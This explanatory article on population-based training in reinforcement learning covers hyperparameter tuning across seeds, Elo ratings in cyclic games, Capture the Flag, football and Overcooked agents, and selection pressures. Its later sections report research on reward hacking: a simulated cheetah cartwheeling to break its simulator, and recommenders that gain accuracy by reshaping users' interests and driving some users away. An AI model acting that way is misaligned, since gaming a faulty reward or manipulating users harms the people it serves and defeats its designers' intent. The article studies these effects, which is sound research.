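| Acrobot | 1 | 305 | 354 | 78 | 137 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 301 | 411 | 88 | 99 |
| Acrobot | 5 | 229 | 472 | 89 | 117 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 405 | 474 | 108 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 78 | 841 | 89 | 168 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 133 | 171 | 151 | 159 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 134 | 661 | 135 | 398 |
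| Pendulum | 10 | 282 | 469 | 145 | 150 |

With one tuning seed, PB2 did better than the other method on Pendulum, but the settings it found did more than ten times worse on new seeds. Using three tuning seeds almost closed this gap. Using more did not reliably help, and Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. The pattern beyond three seeds is uncertain because results varied greatly between tuning runs. For example, PB2's result of 661 on Pendulum has a standard deviation of 586.

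These tests discard the trained weights, so they show that an agent's success was weak evidence for its hyperparameters, not that PB2's original agents were bad. An agent that learned to balance a pendulum through a lucky start can still balance it. The Humanoid schedules scored about a quarter lower when the CWI group replayed them on new networks, probably also because luck had helped the original runs.

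The problem also appeared on larger tasks, where Eimer and colleagues tuned on five seeds and tested on ten new ones. In one case, on the game BigFish, PB2's settings did about five times worse on the new seeds. On simulated-robot tasks, random search fitted the tuning seeds more closely when its budget rose from 16 runs to 64. This is expected from the winner's curse, because a larger search has more chances to find settings that were merely lucky.

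Running more seeds per setting is not always the best use of a fixed budget. In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020) found that repeating runs of each setting did not help them find settings that worked better across seeds on two balancing tasks. They preferred Bayesian optimisation with a selection rule that allows for noise. This approach can pool information from similar settings, so no single setting has to be measured precisely.

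Too few seeds can also change which learning algorithm looks best. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose hyperparameters on two of six environments and then evaluated them on all six with 250 seeds. Choosing hyperparameters with three seeds made the conclusions vary more than choosing them with 100, so evaluating with 250 seeds did not make up for a noisy choice of hyperparameters.

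## What did selection favour in game-playing agents?

In a game, an agent's score depends on its opponents, unlike in a single-agent task such as making a simulated robot walk. A chess program might win 90 per cent of its games against beginners and 10 per cent against grandmasters with the same weights. When the workers in a population play one another, each worker's fitness changes as the others train, copy and mutate, even if its own weights stay the same.

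When workers play each other, every win for one is a loss for another, so the population's average win rate is always 50 per cent, however fast they are all improving. Measuring their progress requires outside opponents, such as scripted bots, people or saved networks.

### Elo ratings

Game-playing populations often use Elo ratings as fitness. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a rating as a measure of a player's relative skill within a given pool. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game:

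P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the players' ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91 per cent. After each game, player i's rating changes by K(s − P), where s is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

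A single rating works only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. Suppose each worker always plays one of three strategies, and rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each in 80 per cent of games. If the strategies are equally common, they all win half their games and have equal ratings. Elo then predicts an even contest between rock and paper, but paper wins 80 per cent of the time.

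The ratings change if the mix of workers changes. With five workers playing rock, five playing paper and ten playing scissors, rock does well because half the workers play scissors. The best-fitting ratings put rock 53 points above scissors and paper 53 points below scissors. Under these ratings, Elo predicts that rock has a 65 per cent chance of beating paper, but the true chance is still 20 per cent.

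Suppose the program applies 20 per cent truncation to these 20 workers, with no further training and no measurement noise. Each of the bottom four copies a different member of the top four.

| Before round | Rock players | Paper players | Scissors players | Rock win rate | Paper win rate | Scissors win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 38% |
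| 3 | 13 | 1 | 6 | 57.5% | 60.5% | 32% |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 44% | 74% | – |

Paper takes over after eight rounds, although it had the lowest win rate at the start. By then no agent plays scissors, the one strategy that would beat it. If training or mutation later produced a scissors player, the cycle could begin again.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the exact condition for Elo to predict every result. Each win probability implies a rating gap, and the gaps around any loop of players must add up to zero. An 80 per cent win rate implies a gap of 241 points. If rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock at that rate, each would have to be rated 241 points above the one it beats, which is impossible.

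*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that the final ratings in a cyclic game also depend on how often each pair of players meets. This is a practical problem, since *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II among the games in which researchers have observed cycles.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019). Two teams of two play for five minutes. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home while their own team's flag is there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. Each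 agent sees only the screen image from its own viewpoint, and most games take place on a new map.

The population had 30 agents, and each trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 games. For each game, the program picked one agent at random and then drew three others, favouring those with similar Elo ratings. Under the published formula, an agent that the first agent would beat 80 per cent of the time was about a fifth as likely to be drawn as an evenly matched one. The program then assigned the four to teams at random, so agents played with many different partners.

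For the exploit step, the program periodically compared an agent with another drawn at random, using their ratings to estimate how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If the difference was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's weights, hyperparameters and internal rewards. The stronger agent probably needed at least a 70 per cent chance of winning. The 2018 preprint gives the threshold as a win probability of "less than 70%", but taken literally, this would make an agent with a 65 per cent chance of winning copy a weaker one.

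After a copy, each inherited value had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent. The agent then trained for 1,000 games before its settings could change again.

### Learning from points, selecting on wins

Winning is a poor training signal for gradient descent, and an agent trained only on wins and losses learned nothing useful. A game lasts 4,500 steps, and its result does not show which actions helped. The agents also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for 37 per cent of its value, and a reward at the end of a full game counted for almost nothing.

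Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 game events. These included picking up a flag, tagging an opponent and seeing the other team capture a flag. The training has two levels:

- Gradient descent adjusts the weights to increase the expected total of the agent's internal rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]. Here ρₜ is the event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the reward that the agent attaches to it, and γ = 0.99 is the discount.
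- Selection favours the internal rewards and hyperparameters of agents whose teams win, whatever total those agents collect by their own rewards.

An agent could set a very high reward for tagging and collect a large total reward by chasing opponents. If its teams lost, its Elo rating would fall, and it would eventually copy another agent, including that agent's reward settings.

The researchers still decided which events were good and which were bad. They assigned rewards of random size, positive for events such as capturing a flag and negative for events such as being tagged. PBT multiplied these rewards by 0.8 or 1.2, which cannot change their sign, so it adjusted only how much each event mattered.

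Early in training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was among the agents' largest. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. Agents also learned early on to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common towards the end.

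### What the ablations show

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the full agent with simpler versions. The full agent's skill rose well above that of strong human players, while the skill of the best self-play agent trained on Quake's standard points levelled off below theirs. In another test, which gave more precise figures, teams of two copies of an agent collected as many flags as they could on new maps without opponents.

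| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 14 |
| Self-play with Quake's standard points | 9 |
| PBT with Quake's standard points | 14 |
| PBT with evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two timescales | 37 |

Evolved rewards raised the total from 14 to 23, so they improved navigation and teamwork even without opponents. However, the internal rewards started with several penalties, while Quake's standard points include none, so some of the gain may have come from having penalties at all. Testing this would require a population that kept its random initial rewards throughout.

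It is also hard to tell what caused the increase from 9 to 14 flags. The self-play agent played only with and against itself, and its hyperparameters did not evolve. The PBT agents had varied partners and opponents, copied one another and adapted their hyperparameters. No version had 30 agents playing together without copying one another, so the gain could have come from the variety of players instead of selection.

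The biggest improvement in this test, from 23 flags to 37, came from the network's design.

### Capture the Flag against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played alongside and against the agents. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. The agents' advantage came partly from accuracy and reaction speed. They hit with 80 per cent of their tags, compared with 48 per cent for people, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

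Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents. On one complex map that the agents had never seen, the testers could win consistently after six hours of practice. They drew maps of the agents' favourite routes and coordinated by voice to avoid those routes. On randomly generated maps, the testers won only 25 per cent of games even after 12 hours.

The agents' habits persisted through 450,000 games within the population, perhaps because no other agent had learned to exploit them. Selection by win rate removes only weaknesses that opponents in the population can exploit. Jaderberg and colleagues list PBT's greediness and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the method's limitations.

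### Simulated football

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used a similar method for two-a-side football. Each simulated player had a ball-shaped body with two arms and could accelerate, turn and jump. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Each match used four agents drawn at random from a population of 32.

Fitness was again an Elo rating. An agent copied another if its predicted chance of beating that agent was below 47 per cent, a gap of only 21 rating points. In Capture the Flag, a 70 per cent threshold would mean a gap of 147 points between the teams. The football agents therefore copied each other over much smaller differences, but Liu and colleagues made the ratings slow to change by setting K to 0.1. A win between two equally rated agents moved their ratings apart by only 0.1 points, so one would need more than 200 net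 wins over the other to open up a 21-point gap.

The weaker agent copied all of the stronger one's weights but only about half of its hyperparameters, chosen at random, and kept its own values for the rest. Each hyperparameter then had a 10 per cent chance of mutating. Agents could not copy until they had trained on two billion frames, and they then had to wait 400 million frames between comparisons.

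The agents received rewards for scoring and penalties for conceding, plus smaller rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal. PBT adjusted the weight of each reward. In one version, it also adjusted a separate discount factor for each reward, which set how far into the future that reward counted.

The reward for moving towards the ball soon became less important, and the agents valued it only over a short horizon. The horizons for goals and for moving the ball towards goal became longer. Selection for winning thus favoured planning further ahead, although PBT is greedy about training progress. The entropy cost and the learning rate of the network that estimated future rewards both fell during training. Both also fall in the hyperparameter collapse that Doulazmi and colleagues describe, so these decreases may not have been the best schedule for the whole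 run.

The penalty for conceding fell almost to zero early in training and rose again towards the end. A similar penalty grew in Capture the Flag, where agents put more emphasis on defence late in training. This is probably because weak opponents rarely score, so defending does little for an agent's win rate until the population has learned to attack.

The agents' play changed along with the rewards. At first all the players chased the ball, and teammates crowded together. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. Liu and colleagues also tested a player who had the ball, with two opponents in front and a teammate to one side. Depending on the teammate's side, the player completed 0 or 31 passes per 100 trials after 5 billion training steps, and 76 or 56 after 80 billion.

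None of the rewards was for passing. Agents could still learn it by gradient descent because passing helped teams score, and selection favoured the agents whose teams won. Better opponents alone might have made passing worthwhile. The experiment does not show how much the changing rewards contributed, because it had no version with fixed weights for the small rewards.

### A cycle in the football results

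Liu and colleagues also found a cycle among teams from ten earlier training runs. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. These figures exaggerate each team's advantage because they include draws, but Liu and colleagues describe the results as non-transitive. In the full tournament, B had the highest Elo rating, 1084, while A came fifth with 1016. These ratings imply that B would beat A in about 60 per cent of matches.

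For the final evaluation, the researchers used Nash averaging instead of relying on Elo. Nash averaging finds a mixture of teams that no single team can beat on average. The mixture contained teams A, B and C, and the researchers judged new agents by their goal difference against those three. Adding duplicates of an existing team does not affect this measure, but it can change Elo ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, adding scissors players raises rock's Elo rating.

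Which agent did best depended on the measure. The agent with separate discount factors had the highest Elo in a tournament among the newly trained teams. Against A, B and C, it learned faster than a version without separate discounts but ended with a worse goal difference. Elo was the fitness during training, so selection could favour agents that were good mainly against the current population.

### AlphaStar's league

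AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, also trained a group of agents against one another but treated them differently. It first trained networks to imitate human games and then placed them in a league. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes three types of agent:

- Main agents train throughout the run without being reset, and the final player comes from this group.
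- Main exploiters play only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against the whole league.

The program saved frozen copies of the agents as future opponents. After saving a main exploiter, it reset that agent's weights. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), a StarCraft II project that re-implemented the league, exploiters restarted from the network trained on human games.

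*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how the training program chose opponents for game-playing agents such as AlphaStar's, and whether it reset the agents' weights. By this account, AlphaStar's agents did not copy stronger ones during training, so they were trained as a population in the broad sense but not with population-based training (PBT).

The difference matters in cyclic games because PBT overwrites a losing strategy, whereas a league can keep it as a frozen opponent. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a saved scissors player would keep beating the paper players after the last active scissors player was gone. Gradient descent would then push the paper players to learn to counter it.

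A league can also keep specialists that PBT would tend to remove. An exploiter that beats the main agent 80 per cent of the time but loses to almost everyone else is a valuable training partner for the main agent. Its overall win rate is low, though, so an exploit step would probably overwrite it. The drawback is that exploiters can be slow to train. When the TStarBot-X team copied AlphaStar's setup, a single exploiter training period took more than ten days.

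*Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) also uses frozen opponents, training attackers against a pool of earlier defenders. Once the attackers' score passes a threshold, the program adds them to the pool of attackers and switches to training the defenders.

### Comparing agents across many games

Fitness was harder to define in DeepMind's XLand project because agents played a huge range of games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated 3D worlds and goals such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. Episodes lasted 900 steps, and an agent earned one point for each step on which it met its goal.

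An average over such tasks can be misleading. Suppose the best possible score is 800 on one task and 20 on another. An agent that improves by 5 per cent of the maximum on the first gains 40 points, twice what it would gain by going from zero to perfect on the second.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable score, based on the strongest mixture of agents trained so far. They then recorded every percentile of an agent's normalised scores from the 0th to the 50th. The lowest percentiles show how badly the agent does on its worst tasks, and the 50th is its median.

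Even a normalised average can hide failures. In an invented example with 20 tasks, a specialist scores 1.0 on nine tasks and zero on the other eleven, while a generalist scores 0.4 on all of them. The specialist has the higher average, 0.45 to 0.40. But at every percentile up to the 50th, the specialist scores zero and the generalist scores 0.4.

One agent counts as better only if it is at least as good at every recorded percentile and better at one or more, so many pairs of agents cannot be ranked. If the specialist mastered 12 of the 20 tasks, it would have a much higher median than the generalist but would still score zero at the lowest percentiles, so neither would count as better. A single average would always rank them, but the ranking would depend on how much success on one task was allowed to make up for failure on another.

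PBT in XLand also adjusted which tasks the agents trained on. Gradient descent trained each agent on the reward from its training tasks, while PBT optimised the choice of tasks to raise the population's percentiles on a separate validation set, so an agent could not improve its fitness just by training on easier tasks.

The normalised scores also reduce the problem with common opponents. Stooke and colleagues define performance on a goal by the worst result against any mixture of known players. In the rock-paper-scissors example, rock does worst against paper, winning 20 per cent of games, while the best mixture of strategies can guarantee 50 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives rock a normalised score of 0.4, however many scissors players there are. Scores can still change when new agents appear, because a new opponent may lower an agent's worst result and a stronger mixture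 may raise the standard used for comparison.

### Partners instead of opponents

An opponent's mistake usually helps an agent in a competitive game, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. When the human makes a mistake, an agent that planned for a reward of 3 in the competitive game receives 7, while an agent that planned for 8 in the cooperative game receives 1.

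Researchers tested the problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. During training, agents also received small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, but these rewards faded to zero.

In the PBT version, three agents trained in every possible pairing, and a mutated copy replaced the worst performer. Fitness therefore measured how well an agent worked with the others in its population, not how well it would work with a person.

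When agents are scored on how well they cooperate with each other, selection favours shared habits, even arbitrary ones. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose a pair scores 1 if both walk the same way and 0 if they collide. With two clockwise agents and one anticlockwise agent, the clockwise agents average 0.5 and the anticlockwise agent scores 0. The anticlockwise agent then copies a clockwise one, and the whole population walks clockwise, although anticlockwise would have worked just as well. A cooperative habit does better as it becomes more common, unlike a strategy in rock-paper-scissors, which does worse.

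Carroll and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in their ring-shaped kitchen. The agents trained by self-play or PBT usually expected movement in only one direction for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them and kept pushing until the person gave way.

The alternative was an agent trained with a model of human play. The researchers made this model by recording pairs of people playing together and training a network to imitate them. In most kitchens, the agent first learned by self-play and then gradually switched to playing with the model. In the tests, a second imitation network, trained on different recordings, stood in for a human partner. The PBT agents did very well with each other but much worse with this stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did better with the stand-in than the PBT agents did.

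The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in five kitchens. People scored significantly more with the agent trained on human data than with the PBT agents (p < 0.01) or the self-play agents (p = 0.01). The researchers excluded 41 games from this analysis, mostly because the person deliberately obstructed the agent or did not try to cook. With the obstructive games included, the advantage over PBT remained significant, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

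The effect was smaller with real people than with the imitation network that stood in for them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the network could not do.

This was a weak test of what a large population could achieve. Three agents can represent only a few styles of play, and the 2017 PBT experiments had found that populations of ten or fewer tended to do poorly. The comparison was also uneven, since only one type of agent had access to human data. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that training with an imitation network may have helped simply because its behaviour was more varied, though they think this unlikely.

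### Later work in Overcooked

In *Smart Team Play*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Moreira-Kanaley (2022) repeated the PBT experiment in two of the kitchens with three random seeds. The table shows average scores with the human stand-in.

| Agent | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68 | 57 |
| PBT | 70 | 110 |
| Imitation of human play | 127 | 59 |
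| Trained with a human model | 129 | 127 |

The PBT agents scored 200 and 207 with one another, so they lost about two thirds of their score in the first kitchen and almost half in the second when they changed partner. PBT was much better than self-play only in the Coordination Ring. Moreira-Kanaley also tried mutating some of the agents heavily at the start of training. This sped up learning in one kitchen but made almost no difference to the final scores with the stand-in, perhaps because selection had removed most of the added variety by then.

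Another approach, fictitious co-play, trains one agent with a pool of partners that learned independently. Because the partners never copy one another, the pool can keep several strategies where selection might have left only one. Moreira-Kanaley cites earlier work in which this method did better than PBT in Overcooked.

A varied pool of training partners may still not reflect what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a game set in a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. When a person tried to make tomato soup, an agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions and spoiled it. The agent's training partners worked in different ways, but all had learned to maximise the same score, so none preferred tomatoes. The paper recommends including partners with different preferences, even if they earn fewer points.

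*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents to work with several deliberately different habits, or conventions. In a study with 25 people in the Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The researchers could match 2,349 of 5,000 situations from these games to one convention with more than 50 per cent probability, so people often behaved in ways that did not clearly fit any one of the trained conventions.

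Agents are also hard to compare when each person plays with only one, as in the study by Carroll and colleagues, because some people are better at the game. In the user study for *CooT* (2025), a method for adapting to new partners, each person instead played with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

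## Can selection reward behaviour that the training loss does not?

The Capture the Flag agents trained on internal rewards but copied one another according to who won, so gradient descent and selection had different targets by design. The targets can also differ unintentionally. A researcher may choose a training loss that does not teach a network a certain behaviour, add PBT to tune the learning rate, and find that the behaviour spreads anyway because it raises fitness.

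### The conditions

A trait can spread through selection if workers differ in it, copies inherit it, and it raises a worker's score before the next comparison.

If the training loss ignores a trait, gradient descent will not reliably produce it, so differences between workers have to come from random starting weights, chance events in training, or mutation. The exploit step then passes the trait on by copying successful workers. A hyperparameter can also be such a trait, for example if changing it makes the evaluation easier. Because selection is greedy, a behaviour that lowers the score now and raises it only after the next comparison will tend to disappear.

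Gradient descent may also work against the trait. The selection term in the Price equation is then positive and the training term negative, and the trait becomes more common if the selection term is larger in magnitude. Suppose a few workers in a large population have a trait that always puts them in the top 20 per cent. Under truncation, each leaves two successors on average, itself and one copy. The trait becomes more common if training removes it from fewer than half of these successors before the next comparison. If the trait adds only half a standard deviation to the score, each worker with it leaves about 1.28 successors, and training must remove it from fewer than 22 per cent of them for the trait to spread. These figures are illustrative and assume normally distributed scores.

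Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to AI systems in general. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence the AI's actions and gain or lose influence through selection. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out many of the more concrete ways motivations can arise.

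### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the most direct test with PBT in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied algorithms that can do better either by improving at a task or by changing their own future data so that the task becomes easier. A recommendation system, for example, could predict clicks more accurately by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. They call such a change in the data auto-induced distributional shift. An incentive to cause it is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

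Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and receives one of these rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but it lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore earns −½ per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0.

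Krueger and colleagues trained the agents with a discount factor of zero, so gradient descent counted only the immediate reward. An agent trained this way should defect. In this test, cooperating means accepting a loss now to improve later conditions, which is the behaviour the researcher meant to exclude, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails.

Each agent had a single weight, which set its probability of defecting. PBT tuned the learning rate, with truncation at 20 per cent. Fitness was the reward on the last step before each comparison.

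### How PBT changed the outcome

The agents almost never learned to cooperate without PBT but often did with it, especially when the population was large and the selection interval was short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

The reward formula shows why. If an agent cooperated with probability c₀ at the previous step and c₁ at this one, its expected reward is

c₀ − ½c₁ − ½

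Gradient descent treats c₀ as fixed because the previous action has already happened, so raising c₁ only lowers the reward. But nearly the same weight produced both actions, so an agent that tends to cooperate now probably cooperated last time too. If both probabilities equal c, the expected reward is (c − 1)/2, which rises with c. Selection uses the same reward as gradient descent, but it compares whole agents and therefore favours the cooperative ones.

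Large populations help because they are more likely to contain a strong cooperator at the start. With the paper's random starting weights, about 1.4 per cent of agents would cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time, so a population of ten has a 13 per cent chance of containing one, and a population of 100 has a 76 per cent chance. Gradient descent also has a weak effect on agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. The push towards defection is only about one twenty-fifth as strong for an agent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time as for one that cooperates half the time.

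PBT produced cooperation even when it compared the agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns ½ while the others earn 0, so another agent copies it. At the next step, the original defector earns −½ because its previous action was defection, while the copy earns ½ because the previous action in its environment was cooperation. The paper describes a cycle that follows. A hand calculation from the published rewards shows that both defectors earn −½ one step later, and cooperators then replace them.

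A second test used ordinary prediction, with a learner that had to predict two random numbers at each step. Both numbers averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. However, if the learner's prediction for the second number was above 0.5, the first number became exactly zero at the next step and was easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number reduces it to about 1.25. Gradient descent pushes that prediction back towards zero. Learners trained without PBT passed the test, but those trained with PBT in large populations often failed.

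Krueger and colleagues then looked for the cause by testing two other algorithms on the prisoner's dilemma. The first was REINFORCE, a basic gradient method for reinforcement learning, which replaced PBT and adjusted the agents to increase their summed reward over the whole interval. It also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step. The second was Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards and was run without an outer loop. With a specially chosen starting point, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, apparently because its estimates mixed the effect of the current action with that of the similar action before it. Without that starting point, it always defected.

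Selection among workers is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, to reveal the hidden incentive in these tests. An algorithm may also reveal the incentive if it optimises over a longer period, or if it credits an action with rewards that an earlier action earned.

### The news recommender

In the content-recommendation experiment, a small neural network predicted which of ten types of article each of ten types of user would click. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning users' tastes, by changing those tastes, or by changing who used the service.

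Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained with PBT to 20 trained independently, and repeated the comparison 20 times with matched random seeds. Selection took place every ten steps, with accuracy as the fitness measure. PBT did not change any hyperparameters here, so all of its effect came from copying weights.

PBT raised accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed the users' interests both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

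A better recommender might change its users faster just because it learns faster, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT had caused more change than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was below. This supports the idea that selection favoured changing the users, but the comparison pooled different stages of training, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The recommenders trained without PBT also changed their users, because the simulation made some change unavoidable.

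### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy is context swapping, which uses N copies of the environment for N learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still gives up reward, but the learner that arrives next in that copy gets the benefit. The cooperator therefore has lower fitness than the learner that follows it, and selection disfavours cooperation.

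In the unit tests, this brought cooperation down almost to the level without PBT. The exception was small populations with very frequent selection. Ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. One possible reason, which the paper does not test, is that after so much copying the next learner to arrive is often a close relative, so helping it helps the same trait spread.

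Context swapping failed in the recommender experiment. It did not significantly affect how much the users changed under PBT, and it slowed learning when PBT was not used. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the 20 audiences became different from one another, so a recommender that suited one could be wrong for the next.

### How far the small experiments carry

The unit tests prove that PBT can reverse the behaviour that gradient descent alone would produce, without any change to the reward, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers built each environment around a known incentive, and an agent with one weight can act on that incentive just by starting with the right value. In a large network, a useful departure from the training loss might need many weights to change together, and a population of eight or even 80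 might never contain a worker with those changes.

The recommender experiment is more realistic in one respect, since 20 workers is a normal size for PBT. But its simulated readers respond to articles by two simple rules, and the results held only if the mix of readers started out fairly even and changed faster than the readers' interests. None of the work discussed here shows the same effect in a large model whose designers had not planted the incentive.

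### Choosing a different score on purpose

Researchers can also create such a mismatch deliberately, as with BLEU in the translation runs. Jaderberg and colleagues describe PBT's main purpose as optimising the measure people care about. In their image-generation runs, gradient descent trained each generator to fool its own discriminator, while selection compared the 45 workers every 5,000 steps using a version of the Inception score.

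This score uses an image classifier to judge the generated pictures:

exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here p(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives each class for picture x, and p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all the pictures. The score is high if the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes.

The standard Inception score uses a classifier trained on ImageNet. For selection, Jaderberg and colleagues used a classifier trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. This classifier was much faster, and using it kept selection from directly optimising the score they planned to report. The reported score still rose from 6.45 to 6.89, so the gain was not confined to the classifier used for selection.

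The two scores did not always agree, however. On the CIFAR-based score, binary tournaments almost tied with truncation, at 6.77 to 6.80. On the ImageNet-based score, the gap was wider, at 6.74 to 6.89. The highest ImageNet-based score any generator reached during training was 7.02, so selecting on the CIFAR version may have missed a slightly better generator, although part of that difference is probably the winner's curse.

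Both versions also use the same formula, so they share some weaknesses. Suppose a generator can produce only ten pictures, one perfect example of each class in a ten-class collection. If the classifier is certain about all of them, the generator gets the maximum score of 10. The formula does not penalise a lack of variety within a class or copying pictures from the training data. Changing the classifier guards against the quirks of one classifier, but detecting these problems requires a different kind of test.

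### The cartwheeling cheetah

Sometimes the score itself is flawed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned agents that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated animal rewarded for moving forwards quickly. Some learned to cartwheel instead of run, and went so fast that the numbers in the simulator overflowed and it stopped working.

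These agents used an algorithm called PETS, in which gradient descent trains networks to predict what each action will do. A separate planner uses the networks to compare sequences of actions and picks those with the most predicted reward. Fitness in the tuning experiments was the agent's average reward over its last three trials.

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PBT, PBT with backtracking to earlier checkpoints, random search, and Hyperband, which stops weak runs early. The evidence is mixed on which of these methods broke the simulator. When the researchers tuned only the settings for training the prediction networks, PBT did best during the search, and its five best workers reached about 50,000 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead to a few agents that learned the rolling gait. But when they trained new agents on HalfCheetah with the settings each method had found, random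 search and Hyperband beat both forms of PBT. Random search and Hyperband also beat ordinary PBT when the researchers tuned all eight hyperparameters together, and the simulator broke again in that experiment.

The paper says only that "some of our tuned agents" learned to roll, and it does not list the tuning method for every run that broke the simulator. A later article, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), credits hyperparameter tuning in general, with either fixed or changing settings. The planner was also maximising the same faulty reward that selection used. The cartwheels are therefore poor evidence that selection among workers is especially likely to exploit a faulty simulator.

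The experiment is more informative about inheritance and timing. When a PBT worker copied another worker's networks but not the data those networks had learned from, average performance fell by 75 per cent with the network-training settings and by 25 per cent with the planner's settings. A copied network soon has to train again, so it seems important to copy the other worker's record of successful trials too.

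Backtracking made selection stricter by replacing poor workers with the best from earlier in the run. This reliably produced agents that ran fast, but it kept them from learning to roll. An agent has to stumble and fall before it can turn the fall into a cartwheel, and backtracking replaced agents at that stage because their scores were low. Greedier selection can prevent useful discoveries in the same way that it prevented this exploit.

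Zhang and colleagues also found that a low training loss did not mean a high reward. In a separate set of 40 runs without PBT, the worst agents predicted their own recent experience better than the best agents did. They kept falling over, and their networks had become good at predicting that.

### Gradient descent exploits faulty rewards too

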